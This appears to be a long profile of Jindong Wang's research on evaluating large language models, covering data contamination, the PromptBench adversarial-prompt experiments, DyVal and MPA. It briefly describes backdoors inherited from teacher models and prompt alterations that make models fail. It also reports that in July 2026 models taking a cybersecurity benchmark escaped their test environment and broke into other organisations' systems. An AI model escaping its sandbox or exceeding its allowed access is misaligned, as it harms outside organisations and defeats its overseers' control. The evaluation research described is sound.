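# Jindong Wang on the trustworthiness of large language models and how to evaluate them

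## Who Jindong Wang is and what he has said in his own name

Jindong Wang is an assistant professor of data science at William & Mary, a public university in Virginia. He studies how to test large language models (LLMs) and how far people can trust them. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text and answer requests written in ordinary language. According to his William & Mary profile, *Jindong Wang*, he received his doctorate from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2019, then worked at Microsoft Research Asia until 2024 and moved to Virginia in January 2025. He came to LLMs from the older subjects of transfer learning, which means reusing a model trained for one job on another, and robust machine learning, the study of how to keep a model working when its data are scarce, unfamiliar or tampered with.

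Wang and his co-authors have argued that evaluating LLMs should be a discipline of its own. Every entry on his evaluation project's list of publications, *Papers*, has several authors. Often a student is listed first and Wang is the corresponding author, who is responsible for the paper. He has accounts on X, LinkedIn and the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Bilibili, but he has written about evaluation in his own name mainly in lecture slides, a course page and a few short texts for institutions.

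### The terms he uses

A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes benchmarks as human-curated. A simple one might hold 1,000 school arithmetic problems and an answer key. Most benchmarks are static, meaning the items don't change between tests. Anyone can usually download them.

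That creates a problem, because developers train LLMs on huge collections of text that may include the test. Researchers call this data contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a type of problem, but 30% of the benchmark's items were in its training data and it has memorized their answers. It will get 30 points from memory and 42 from ability (60% of the remaining 70), for a score of 72%. That is 12 points above its real ability, and a reader can't tell this from the score alone.

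Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs change. A model that can label a film review as positive or negative should still be able to do so when the instruction contains a typo. An adversarial prompt is an instruction that someone has altered to make the model fail, while keeping the meaning about the same. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ in kind from what a model was trained on, such as hospital notes for a model trained only on film reviews. In his 2023 slides, Wang used "robustness" only for resistance to attack and "generalization" for coping with unseen inputs, but in a paper on ChatGPT from the same year, he and his co-authors put both under robustness.

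Psychometrics is the science of measuring human abilities and traits through tests. Two pupils may both get six out of ten questions right, one by solving the easy ones and the other by solving some hard ones and missing some easy ones. A psychometrician would want to know how difficult each question was, and which ability it tested, before treating the pupils as equally able. Researchers who use ideas from psychometrics to evaluate LLMs want to interpret benchmark scores in the same way.

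### The 2023 slides

Wang set out his case at length in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial at the data-mining conference ACM SIGKDD. It has five named authors but only two listed speakers. Jindong Wang covered the overview, robustness and the closing part on large models. Haohan Wang of the University of Illinois covered out-of-distribution generalization and interpretability.

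He opened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to read and do arithmetic but was responding to its master. A right answer does not show how the answerer got it. He then gave reasons to care about trustworthiness. One was that nine in ten machine learning problems have nothing to do with it, but "the remaining 10% will irreversibly destroy everything". He gave no source for the ratio and did not say how the destruction would happen. The line is from a slide and was probably meant to get the audience's attention, so I don't treat it as a forecast.

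In the part on robustness, Wang described a problem from transfer learning that comes back in his later work. Developers often build a new model (the "student") by adjusting an existing one (the "teacher") with a small amount of their own data. The student inherits the teacher's weaknesses, including backdoors that an attacker has planted. Wang put the inheritance rate at 53% to 98%. His group's method, ReMoS, identifies which of the teacher's weights (the numbers that training sets) matter for the student's task, keeps those, and restarts the others from random values. On image tasks, this removed more than 75% of the inherited defects and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On language tasks, where the problem was worse, it removed 50% to 61% and lowered accuracy by at most 3%.

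Wang turned to evaluation in the closing part of *Trustworthiness in the era of large models*, starting from the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. He called the history of AI a history of developing and evaluating, and concluded, "Without proper evaluation, there will be no guarantee for true intelligence." Read literally, this claims too much, since no test can guarantee intelligence and an untested system might be intelligent anyway. He needs only the weaker claim that without a sound test, nobody can tell whether a system is intelligent.

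Wang explained his doubts about existing tests mostly through links, including an analysis of GPT-4's results after decontamination, a news report about ChatGPT and copyright, and a rebuttal headed "No, GPT4 can't ace MIT". The common worry seems to be that a high score can come from text the model has already seen, or from a badly run test. He also cited his group's own experiments with PromptBench, a set of altered prompts, in which typos and changes of wording were enough to lower the scores of the models they tried. He conceded that nobody could reproduce results obtained on the version of ChatGPT available to outside programs, because OpenAI kept changing it, and that his group had no access to GPT-4 at all.

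He then put four questions to the field:

1. What is the "golden Turing test" for LLMs?
2. How can researchers measure the gap between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities?
3. How can they guarantee that an evaluation is correct?
4. How can evaluation support all the other work on LLMs, such as alignment, safety and verification?

Wang noted where answers to these questions might come from but did not answer them himself. He connected the human–AGI gap with benchmark design and metrics, and the correctness of evaluations with learning theory, the mathematics of when results on a sample carry over to new cases. Correctness looks like the hardest of the four questions. A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and guaranteeing anything from a sample requires knowing what population it represents. For LLMs, that population is difficult even to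 define, because people ask them about practically everything.

Wang divided the work on trustworthiness into evaluation, which finds a model's strengths and limits, and enhancement, which repairs the limits with existing machine learning techniques, preferably ones that use few resources. He had some evidence that simply making models bigger would not fix these limits. In his group's OOD experiments, a model's architecture mattered more than its number of parameters, and large models could overfit, fitting their training data so closely that they did worse on other data. In work on data where some categories are rare, more pre-training data did not improve performance either.

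His examples of enhancement include FedCLIP and EmotionPrompt. FedCLIP adapts CLIP, a model that connects images with text, through federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Wang reported a 9% improvement in OOD generalization with 283 times fewer trainable parameters. EmotionPrompt draws on psychology, adding emotional appeals to a prompt to get better answers. Much of this is ordinary performance work, which counts as trustworthiness because Wang's definition includes generalization. All of it concerns the models of 2023, and we can infer little about current models from his specific findings.

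### Teaching and tutorials in 2025

In his first semester at William & Mary, Wang taught a course on trustworthy AI. He told students on its web page, *Course information*, that the key to AI safety is to build "a great wall of trustworthiness". He approached safety in the syllabus largely as an extension of existing machine learning research. Most weeks covered subjects he had worked on before LLMs, such as transfer learning, adversarial robustness and federated learning. About two weeks covered trustworthy LLMs, with readings that included his own papers on altered prompts and on DyVal, a method for generating fresh test items, as well as *Constitutional AI*, a paper on training models to be harmless.

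On February 25, 2025, Wang co-presented a four-hour tutorial, *Evaluating Large Language Models*, in Philadelphia at the annual conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. His co-presenters were Kaijie Zhu of the University of California, Santa Barbara, Linyi Yang and Yue Zhang of Westlake University, and Yue Feng of the University of Birmingham. They covered background and evaluation approaches first, then adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness, and finally dynamic evaluation, reasoning, safety, user evaluation and evaluation in social science.

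The biggest addition since Wang's 2023 slides is dynamic evaluation, which tests models on items newly generated or altered for each test. It addresses contamination, because a model cannot have memorised a question that did not exist when it was trained. It also addresses what the presenters called fixed complexity. The questions in a static benchmark never get harder, so once the best models answer nearly all of them, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between those models. A generator can instead produce harder questions. Safety, which the 2023 slides covered through DecodingTrust, a joint study of toxicity, privacy and other risks in GPT models, now had its own part. User evaluation and social science were new headings. Enhancement, half of Wang's scheme in 2023, had no heading.

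AAAI (2025) published a joint abstract with Wang as the main contact. In it, the presenters attribute concerns about the security and risks of LLMs "mainly" to a lack of understanding of what the models can and cannot do. This diagnosis is convenient for people who evaluate models, and only partly convincing. As CSET points out, a model that can find security holes in software carries more risk of misuse than one that cannot. Its developer may understand that ability fully and still have a dangerous product, because someone has to decide what to do about the risk once evaluation has revealed it.

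Later that year, Zhu, Pu and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Multi-modal Models* (2025), a tutorial on models that handle images as well as text, repeated the diagnosis almost word for word at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Wang's homepage, *Jindong Wang*, lists CVPR 2025 among the places where he has given tutorials, but the tutorial's schedule assigns all the talks to four other people, so the tutorial is weak evidence of his own views.

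### The statement for the Future of Life Institute

Wang gives his most personal explanation of his work in *Jindong Wang*, a short, undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute runs a community of researchers in AI existential safety, which aims to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and it asks them in their profiles why they care. Wang answers that as a machine learning researcher he thought he understood current AI models, but "I was wrong". He found it extremely difficult to know why LLMs generalize or fail to. With earlier kinds of machine learning, he writes, researchers could at least offer some interpretation. So he shifted his focus to understanding and evaluating AI.

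The profile lists his post at William & Mary, which suggests it was written around the time he moved there or later. The 2023 slides show that the shift was more than a year old by then, so he was recalling his motive after the fact. The motive is still believable, because his specialty, transfer learning, studies when a model's abilities carry over to new data, and LLMs had made that question much harder to answer.

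Wang also writes that people should better understand and control AI's potential risks "before applying it to everyone". He co-organised a workshop on trustworthy models called *Trust Before Use* (2025). ChatGPT and its rivals were already in wide use, but Wang does not discuss whether companies should have held them back, or who should decide when people understand the risks well enough. He gives no probability of catastrophe, no timeline and no policy demand. By contrast, CSET notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks committing them to certain actions if their models score high on risk evaluations.

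He also does not explain how a failure of understanding could become an existential danger. His one example of relevant research is DyVal, which he presents as a way to understand AI capabilities and so assess their risks better. DyVal generates problems in mathematics, logic and algorithms. A more accurate measure of reasoning could well help someone judge how dangerous a model is, but he does not say how in the statement.

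He mentions a long collaboration with "Jose", who shares his interests. Wang gives no surname, but he probably means José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, a specialist in AI evaluation with whom he has worked on measuring general abilities. Hernández-Orallo is also the only José among the faculty members listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*.

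Hernández-Orallo's views help explain the affinity. In April 2023 he gave a keynote at Microsoft Research's *Workshop on Understanding and Evaluating Big Models for Human Intelligence* (2023). He argued that AI's "leaderboard culture" had led to a crisis of predictability, in which researchers could rank models by total score but could not predict what a model would do on a new task. He proposed borrowing from psychology, including item response theory, which relates a test-taker's chance of success to the difficulty of each question. Xiting Wang, another researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, hosted him. Jindong Wang was not on the programme.

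### The Amazon and Google awards

Wang won research funding from Amazon and Google in October 2025, according to his homepage. William & Mary reported the details in an article that its communications staff drafted with ChatGPT and then edited, so only the direct quotations can safely be attributed to him.

Amazon's award is $70,000 plus $30,000 in computing credits for a project on how to arrange teams of AI agents, LLM-based programs that carry out tasks together. Wang said the project "aims to rethink how AI agents work together". He hopes that learning the best structures for collaboration will make such systems more robust, transparent and powerful. Google's $30,000 gift is for work on flaws that models pick up from imperfect pre-training data. Wang called it "a step toward making foundation models safer and more inclusive".

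Both projects belong to what he called "enhancement" in 2023. The Google project resembles a problem he worked on earlier, in which student models inherit their teachers' defects. It is harder because he wants to correct the flaws without seeing the proprietary data that caused them.

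## The 2023 survey that called evaluation a discipline

*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is Jindong Wang's fullest published case for making evaluation a discipline. He wrote it with 15 other people, who posted it with him in July 2023, and an ACM journal published it in 2024. The two lead authors are Yupeng Chang and Xu Wang of Jilin University, and the corresponding authors are Jindong Wang and Jilin's Yuan Wu. The argument is therefore the group's, though Jindong Wang made several of the same points in his slides that year.

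### What, where and how

"A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models" sorts research by what to evaluate (the task), where to evaluate (the dataset or benchmark), and how to evaluate (the scoring method).

The hospital must first decide what the model is for. If it wants a chatbot for patients, it would learn little from a medical licensing exam alone. "A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models" divides medical uses into answering queries, passing exams and assisting clinicians, and the early results it collects differ a lot between uses. Without special training, ChatGPT reached or came close to the pass mark on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, but it fell below the pass mark on a primary care assessment. On fertility questions it gave answers much like those in existing sources, but it could not cite sources reliably and sometimes risked making things up.

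Next, the hospital must choose where to test. It could use MultiMedQA, which combines six existing datasets with a new one and covers exam questions, medical research and health questions from the public. A hospital in China might prefer CMB, a benchmark based on Chinese language and medicine, because an English test may not fit local practice.

The last choice is how to score the answers. The authors call an evaluation automatic if a computer can calculate the score. For multiple-choice questions, the computer can just check an answer key. It can also measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers but gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error averages these gaps across all levels of confidence.

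Fairness is one example of why the choice of metric matters. Demographic parity difference measures how much more often a model gives a certain output, such as "see a doctor today", to one group than to another. That would be a poor metric for a hospital whose patient groups have different needs. Equalized odds difference accounts for those needs by comparing two rates across groups: how often the model refers people who need a doctor, and how often it refers people who don't. The larger of the two gaps is the score.

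Evaluating free-text advice usually requires human judges. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests that judges assess accuracy, relevance, fluency, transparency, safety and fit with human values. It adds that the number of judges and their expertise matter, and that human ratings can vary a lot.

This scheme is a useful checklist, but the hospital can't use it to decide which score would justify using the model. It also has no separate place for what happens when patients read the answers, and a correct answer can still do harm if patients misunderstand it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite a count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations up to December 2023 accounted for how people interact with the system.

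### The argument from history

Chang and colleagues give the same short history of AI as Wang does in his slides. Their main example is the perceptron, an early neural network that enthusiasts in the 1950s saw as a route to general intelligence. It could not learn XOR ("exclusive or"), a rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Algebra shows why. A perceptron multiplies its two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 only if the total exceeds a threshold t. For it to output 0 when both inputs are 0, t must be at least 0. For it to output 1 when only one input is 1, w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, and therefore t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. More training can't fix this, but adding a layer between input and output can.

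The authors conclude that evaluation reveals the limits of current systems and helps researchers design better ones. XOR supports this conclusion, but it is an unusually favourable example because the failure had a provable cause that pointed to a repair. A score of 62% on a medical benchmark doesn't identify a cause or a repair. Most benchmarks measure only how often a model fails, so evaluators who want to guide design also have to find out why.

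### What "discipline" means

Near the end of the survey, under the heading "Evaluation as a new discipline", the authors call for people to treat evaluation as "an essential discipline to drive the success of LLMs and other AI models", because existing methods can't fully test what LLMs can do. They seem to use "discipline" to mean a subject that deserves serious research of its own, for the sake of building better models.

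Wang and his co-authors don't say what theories or standards of proof the discipline would have, who would train its members, or who would pay them. They also don't ask whether a field that exists to help models succeed can judge those models impartially. Evaluators who find that a chatbot is unfit for patients have done something valuable even if nobody ever improves it.

Weidinger and colleagues fill in some of what is missing by arguing that a science of evaluation needs theories that yield testable hypotheses, and instruments whose results are consistent and apply outside the test. It must also improve those instruments over time. When early thermometers disagreed, for example, people built better ones and came to understand temperature better. Institutions matter too, partly because testing has become expensive. Running HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022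 cost $38,000 in access fees and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours.

Other researchers would prefer to draw on an existing discipline instead of founding one. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that evaluators should learn from the social sciences how to design and use measuring instruments. They also want people with different perspectives to join the debate about which concepts to measure.

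The word "new" is the weakest part of the claim. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, found 22 recurring concerns about evaluation in language processing and machine learning, and asked how far researchers are "reinventing wheels". Yet their findings also suggest that the field needs more discipline, because researchers keep forgetting problems that have already been discussed. Seven of the concerns, including two about statistical tests, did not appear in the reviewed papers from 2022 to 2024. Fourteen, including construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure), have no specific item in either of the two major conference checklists they examined.

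### The seven challenges

Chang and colleagues set out seven challenges for the field:

1. Find out which tasks would measure artificial general intelligence, drawing on education, psychology and the social sciences.
2. Test behaviour in open environments, for example by having an LLM control a robot in real situations.
3. Test robustness on more varied data and in more respects.
4. Replace static benchmarks with dynamic evaluation.
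5. Make sure that the evaluation systems themselves are trustworthy.
6. Build unified systems that support all kinds of work on LLMs, including alignment, safety and fine-tuning.
7. Use the results to improve models.

The first and sixth would make evaluation more general, but Weidinger and colleagues think that evaluations can't be "one size fits all" and that researchers should replace broad claims about general intelligence with measures of specific uses. They are surely right about the hospital, but the answer is less clear for the developer of a general chatbot, because nobody can list everything its users will ask.

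Cao, Hong and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in a later survey, *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*. They treat each prompt as potentially its own task, so they organise benchmarks around five capabilities: knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, handling images as well as text, and safety. They also describe a shift from manual to automated evaluation, in which software writes the tests and LLMs grade the answers. Their survey shows that researchers took up dynamic testing in earnest, along with behavioural testing of models that navigate, operate phones or control household robots.

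### How to tell whether a test is really new

The fifth challenge is the most fundamental, because the fourth depends on it. The authors ask, "how can we ensure that dynamic testing truly generates out-of-distribution examples?" They offer no method, but note that little research existed and expect the answer to involve measurement theory and probability. Their review includes an example of an untrustworthy evaluation, in which researchers reported that GPT models could solve MIT exams but had accidentally put the correct answers in the prompts.

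A new test item can still closely resemble a model's training data. For example, a generator might turn a problem about Anna buying three apples into one about Omar buying seven pears. The second problem is new, but a model trained on thousands like it may hardly need to reason. To know whether the problem is out-of-distribution, an evaluator would have to compare it with the training data, which many developers keep secret. A recent date doesn't guarantee that an item is unfamiliar either. As Cao and colleagues point out, a model can learn about a film from its promotion before the film comes out.

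Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data for items with the same content as a test item but different wording. The training data for Olmo, an LLM, contained such duplicates for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems and for every test problem in MBPP, another coding benchmark. When they trained models on duplicates and tested them on other items from the same benchmark, accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of duplication, though the effect varied between benchmarks. Most of the gain did not carry over to similar benchmarks. A score on new questions can therefore still overstate what a model can do if it has trained on duplicates of other questions from the same benchmark.

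Rewriting old questions is not a dependable cure. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tried 20 ways of updating benchmarks. They took ten models that had passed checks for contamination, then deliberately trained them on the original tests. For each method they calculated two numbers:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite.
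- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the original test.

No method resisted contamination significantly better than the unaltered test across all the benchmarks, and none did well on both resistance and fidelity. Four methods that changed the meaning of the questions resisted contamination better on the two benchmarks where the team tried them, but they had lower fidelity.

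One of the 20 methods, MPA, came from Wang's own group. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it raised resistance from 0.882 to 0.901 after mild contamination, but its fidelity was only 0.686. On another benchmark, it turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the official answer wrong. A test with low fidelity isn't always bad, since the new questions may simply be harder, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. The team used fairly small models and did not study tests generated from scratch, such as DyVal, which also came from Wang's group.

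In *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that researchers also lack agreed standards for dynamic tests, and propose six: correct answers, low cost at scale, little overlap between generated tests, stable difficulty, diversity, and a process that people can interpret. These are sensible, but they don't answer the question from 2023, because the criteria for overlap and diversity compare a generated test with its source or with other generated tests, not with the model's training data.

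The best partial answer so far is an indirect check. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination into five types, only one of which a private test set prevents. For the "new item, old template" type, they advise evaluators to choose harmless changes in advance, such as different names or numbers, and report scores on both the original and changed versions. A score gap larger than chance would explain is evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on the template. Their five-type scheme still needs work, because two outside coders who applied it to published documents often agreed little more than they would have by chance.

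Another of the five types, in which a model uses tools to look up the answers during the test, barely applied to the chatbots of 2023. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Investigators disagree about whether the models reached an answer key.

Chang and colleagues were right to look to measurement theory, but they made little use of it. They did report some early psychological testing, and the results are a reason for caution about giving human tests to machines. Many models answered personality questionnaires unreliably. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people on a test of emotional intelligence, but the same researchers found that some models reached human levels without humanlike mechanisms. Psychometrics also offers ways to judge individual test items, which language researchers were already using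 in 2016, as Dhar and colleagues show. A recent example is *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing safety, security and privacy that combines newly generated items with estimates of how well each one separates stronger models from weaker ones.

### How the survey has aged

Chang and colleagues warned that models would improve and that some of the limitations they described would disappear. Their lists of what LLMs can and can't do are now out of date. For example, they reported that GPT-4 and its predecessors could not take part in mathematical research, but LLMs now can. The lists were unreliable even in 2023. They include "robust arithmetic reasoning" among the successes, yet Chang and colleagues report elsewhere that most models struggled with division and logarithms. They do say that each result depends on the dataset used.

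The survey also found no evidence that any one benchmark or protocol is the most useful. It infers from this that no single model is best at everything, but a lack of agreement about tests isn't evidence about how models rank. The finding matters more for the survey's own proposal. To show that one protocol is better than another, researchers would need to agree on what a good protocol should achieve, such as predicting how a model will perform in use, and the survey doesn't provide that criterion.

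Two years later, Cao and colleagues did not find a settled answer either. They see a basic mismatch between finite test sets and models whose abilities keep growing. One response they discuss is to predict the performance of large models from that of smaller ones. Another is to measure how much of its internal components a model uses to reach an answer, on the theory that a model that does equally well while using less of them has more unused ability.

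## Experiments with altered prompts and newly generated tests

Wang's case for robust and dynamic evaluation rests largely on experiments that he and his co-authors ran between early 2023 and early 2024. The scores are out of date because companies have long since replaced the models tested, but the methods and the objections to them have held up better.

### ChatGPT in early 2023

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu et al., 2023), first author Jindong Wang and 12 colleagues tested the chatbot a few months after its release. OpenAI did not yet let outside programs use ChatGPT, so they could run only a little over 2,000 test examples.

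Most of the test examples measured ChatGPT's resistance to adversarial changes. They came from AdvGLUE, which adds typos and distractions to older language tests, and from ANLI, a set of hard questions about whether one statement follows from another. To test ChatGPT on unfamiliar data, Wang's team used product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with 50 possible diagnoses. Both datasets came out in 2022, after ChatGPT's training text reportedly ended in 2021. The team conceded that ChatGPT might still have trained on similar material.

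ChatGPT beat all nine comparison models on all six adversarial classification tasks, but it misjudged the sentiment of 59 of 148 altered sentences (40%) and got 55% of the ANLI questions wrong. On the Flipkart reviews it only tied DeBERTa-L, which has 435 million parameters compared with ChatGPT's reported 175 billion. On DDXPlus it scored 20 out of 100, where guessing would score 4.

These results don't show how many of the errors the alterations caused. The error rates include questions ChatGPT would have got wrong anyway, and the main results give no scores on the unaltered versions.

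### Small changes to the prompt

PromptBench, which Wang's group released in June 2023, measured that loss directly. The group later renamed the paper *PromptRobust*, and the figures below come from that version (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Counts and averages differ between versions. Kaijie Zhu did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, and Wang is the corresponding author.

The team altered the instruction and left the material it applied to alone. Someone who asks a model to label 1,000 reviews uses the same instruction for all of them, so one typo can affect 1,000 answers. The alterations work at four levels:

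- Characters: typos.
- Words: synonyms, or other words that fit the context.
- Sentences: irrelevant text at the end of the instruction.
- Meaning: English translations of instructions in six other languages, to imitate how people from different countries might phrase a request.

Zhu and colleagues produced 4,788 altered prompts for 13 datasets and eight tasks, including translation, grammar, reading comprehension and mathematics. To compare results across tasks, they defined the performance drop rate (PDR):

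PDR = 1 − (score with the altered prompt ÷ score with the original prompt)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 52%, the PDR is 1 − 52/80 = 35%. A model that falls from 40% to 12% also loses 28 points, but its PDR is 70%. A negative PDR means the altered prompt raised accuracy.

Word changes reduced performance the most, with an average performance drop rate of 33% for the more effective of two methods. (The paper's introduction gives 39%, which doesn't match its results.) The rate was 22% for translated phrasing, 17% to 21% for typos, and 11% to 12% for irrelevant sentences. In one failure, a misspelling of "determine" in the instruction had more influence on the model's output than the word "awful" in the review.

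PDR varied even more between models than between alterations. It averaged 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. On one sentiment test with two possible answers, Vicuna's PDR was 83%, so its accuracy was at most 17%, while guessing would get about 50%. Vicuna probably failed to give usable answers much of the time. GPT-4's average may understate its vulnerability. Attacking it directly cost too much, so the team reused prompts they had altered to defeat ChatGPT, and such prompts usually did little harm to other models.

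Zhu and colleagues used software that searched for changes that would make a model fail, going through the test data about 100 times for each prompt on average. A PDR of 33% is therefore closer to a bad case than to the usual effect of ordinary mistakes, which they say the alterations imitate. Some alterations may also have changed the prompts' meaning, though at least 85% of the people in a human check found the prompts acceptable, and leaving out the unacceptable ones did not change the conclusions. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut the average PDR from about a third to 21%.

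The name PromptBench now refers to a software library that combines the attacks with tools for loading models, writing prompts and analysing results, so that other researchers can build their own tests (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, *PromptBench*, 2023). The library also supports dynamic evaluation. Altering an instruction does not address contamination, because the questions that follow it are still public.

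### Questions built from graphs

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, wrote a program that generates reasoning questions from scratch. Wang is again the corresponding author. The program starts from a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, with arrows between them that never lead back to where they began. An arithmetic question takes five steps:

1. The program draws a tree of a chosen size. With three levels and two branches at each node, it has four nodes at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top.
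2. It puts a random number from 1 to 10 in each bottom node, say A = 7, B = 5, C = 9 and D = 6.
3. It picks a random operation for every other node, say E = A + B, F = C − D and G = E × F.
4. It calculates upwards and gets E = 12, F = 3 and G = 36, so it knows the answer before the question exists in words.
5. It describes each node in a stock sentence, such as "The value of A is 7" or "E gets its value by adding together A and B", and asks for the value of G.

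With six possible operations and ten possible numbers, a tree of this shape has 6³ × 10⁴ = 2.16 million versions. A tree with a fourth level would contain seven operations and eight numbers, which would allow about 28 trillion versions and make the question harder. Evaluators can also add difficulty with more branches, irrelevant sentences or a confusing order, but extra levels reduce GPT-3.5's performance the most.

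DyVal covers six other tasks: linear equations, three kinds of logic and two problems about networks. In the reachability task, the model must say whether the arrows lead from one node to another. In the maximum-sum path task, it must find the route whose nodes have the highest total. Zhu and colleagues generated 500 questions at a time, at four levels of complexity. These are the accuracies on six of the tasks when the question gave the facts in a convenient order:

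| Task | GPT-4, simplest | GPT-4, most complex | GPT-3.5, simplest | GPT-3.5, most complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 98% | 79% | 95% | 72% |
| Linear equations | 56% | 39% | 36% | 14% |
| True/false (Boolean) logic | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Deductive logic | 100% | 96% | 82% | 56% |
| Reachability | 84% | 63% | 60% | 49% |
| Maximum-sum path | 37% | 17% | 29% | 5% |

The gap between the two models was often wider on the complex questions, which supports making difficulty adjustable. But complexity for a program isn't the same as difficulty for people. On the most complex mathematics and logic questions, both models scored higher than the average of 82 human participants on most tasks.

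A test made of new questions can still have ordinary flaws. When the team balanced the reachability questions so that half the answers were "True", GPT-3.5 answered "True" every time and scored 50% at every level. Its reachability scores in the table are therefore weak evidence of its ability to trace a route. Four smaller models scored zero or close to it on everything. Three of them had done well on existing benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues suspected contamination or poor training data. But even guessing gets some true-or-false questions right, so these models more likely failed to give answers in the required format.

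Anyone who downloads the generator can also use it to produce unlimited training questions. The team trained GPT-3.5 on generated questions from the three easier levels and tested it on the most complex level. Its reachability score rose from 50% to 97%, and its score on abductive logic (reasoning back from a conclusion to its premises) rose from 55% to 85%. Memorised answers can't explain the gain, because the test questions were new and harder. The model may have learned a general method, or only how to handle questions in this format.

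The trained GPT-3.5 did better on some general language benchmarks and worse on others, falling from 59% to 45% on one. In a separate experiment, training Llama 2 on DyVal questions improved its scores on six existing reasoning benchmarks, so some of the skill carried over. Zhu and colleagues present this as a benefit, which it is for developers. For evaluators, it means that a model can be familiar with a type of question even when the question itself is new, a doubt that Wang's survey raised about dynamic tests. Evaluators could keep the question generator secret, but then outsiders couldn't check it.

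DyVal also has a narrow range, because it works best on tasks with a structure that a program can build and solve, and few everyday requests are like that. The team had GPT-4 turn one arithmetic puzzle into a story about warehouse space, but found it hard to verify that such stories made sense and left the idea for later.

### Old questions in new words

Five months later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite existing benchmark questions. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* describes the method, which is also known as MPA or DyVal 2. A "probing agent" writes a new version of a question. A "judge agent", which is the same model with different instructions, compares the new version with the original and accepts or rejects it. If the judge agent rejects it, the probing agent tries again.

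The team borrowed three abilities from psychometrics and assigned the rewrites to them:

- Language understanding: paraphrase the question, paraphrase the answer options, or shuffle the options.
- Problem solving: add details that are related to the question but don't help to answer it.
- Domain knowledge: add a plausible but wrong option.

All six models did worse on the rewritten versions of all four benchmarks. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84.4% to 68.9% on MMLU, from 96.2% to 84.7% on the science questions of ARC-C, and from 95.2% to 88.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a selection of reasoning tasks from BBH, it fell only from 88.5% to 87.8%.

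Zhu and colleagues took the drops as signs of contamination, especially on MMLU and ARC-C, where they were generally larger. That comparison isn't fair, because those two benchmarks received all five kinds of rewrite and the others received only two. Even so, one model, Mixtral, lost more on GSM8K than on MMLU.

The rewritten questions may also be harder. Adding a fifth answer option, for example, cuts the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 20%. Some rewrites are flawed. Thirty people checked 1,800 of them and judged that 94% were equivalent to the originals and 97% still had correct answers. A 3% rate of wrong answers could explain a few of the 15.5 points that GPT-4-Turbo lost on MMLU, but not most of them.

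Even so, some of the paper's printed examples have problems. One original question asks what will happen to a planet that rotates faster after a meteorite impact. The answer is that its days will become shorter, but the rewritten question states this before asking for the consequence. Another original question quotes the historian Edward Gibbon on Roman religion and asks what he meant. The rewrite leaves out the quotation, so a reading question becomes partly a test of memory. These examples make it easier to understand the low fidelity that Sun and colleagues later measured for this method.

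The best evidence for memorisation comes from a control experiment. The team collected 30 new reasoning questions, which no model could have trained on, and GPT-4 scored 60% on both the originals and the rewrites. If rewriting alone made questions harder, the score should have dropped here too. This is the right experiment, but it is much too small, because a drop the size of GPT-4-Turbo's on GSM8K, 6.7 points, would amount to two questions out of 30.

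Zhu and colleagues then made a separate test for each ability and found that the scores rose and fell together. The correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.994 between language understanding and problem solving, and 0.986 for each of the other two pairs. They compared this to the *g* factor, the general intelligence that some psychologists infer from people's scores on different tests.

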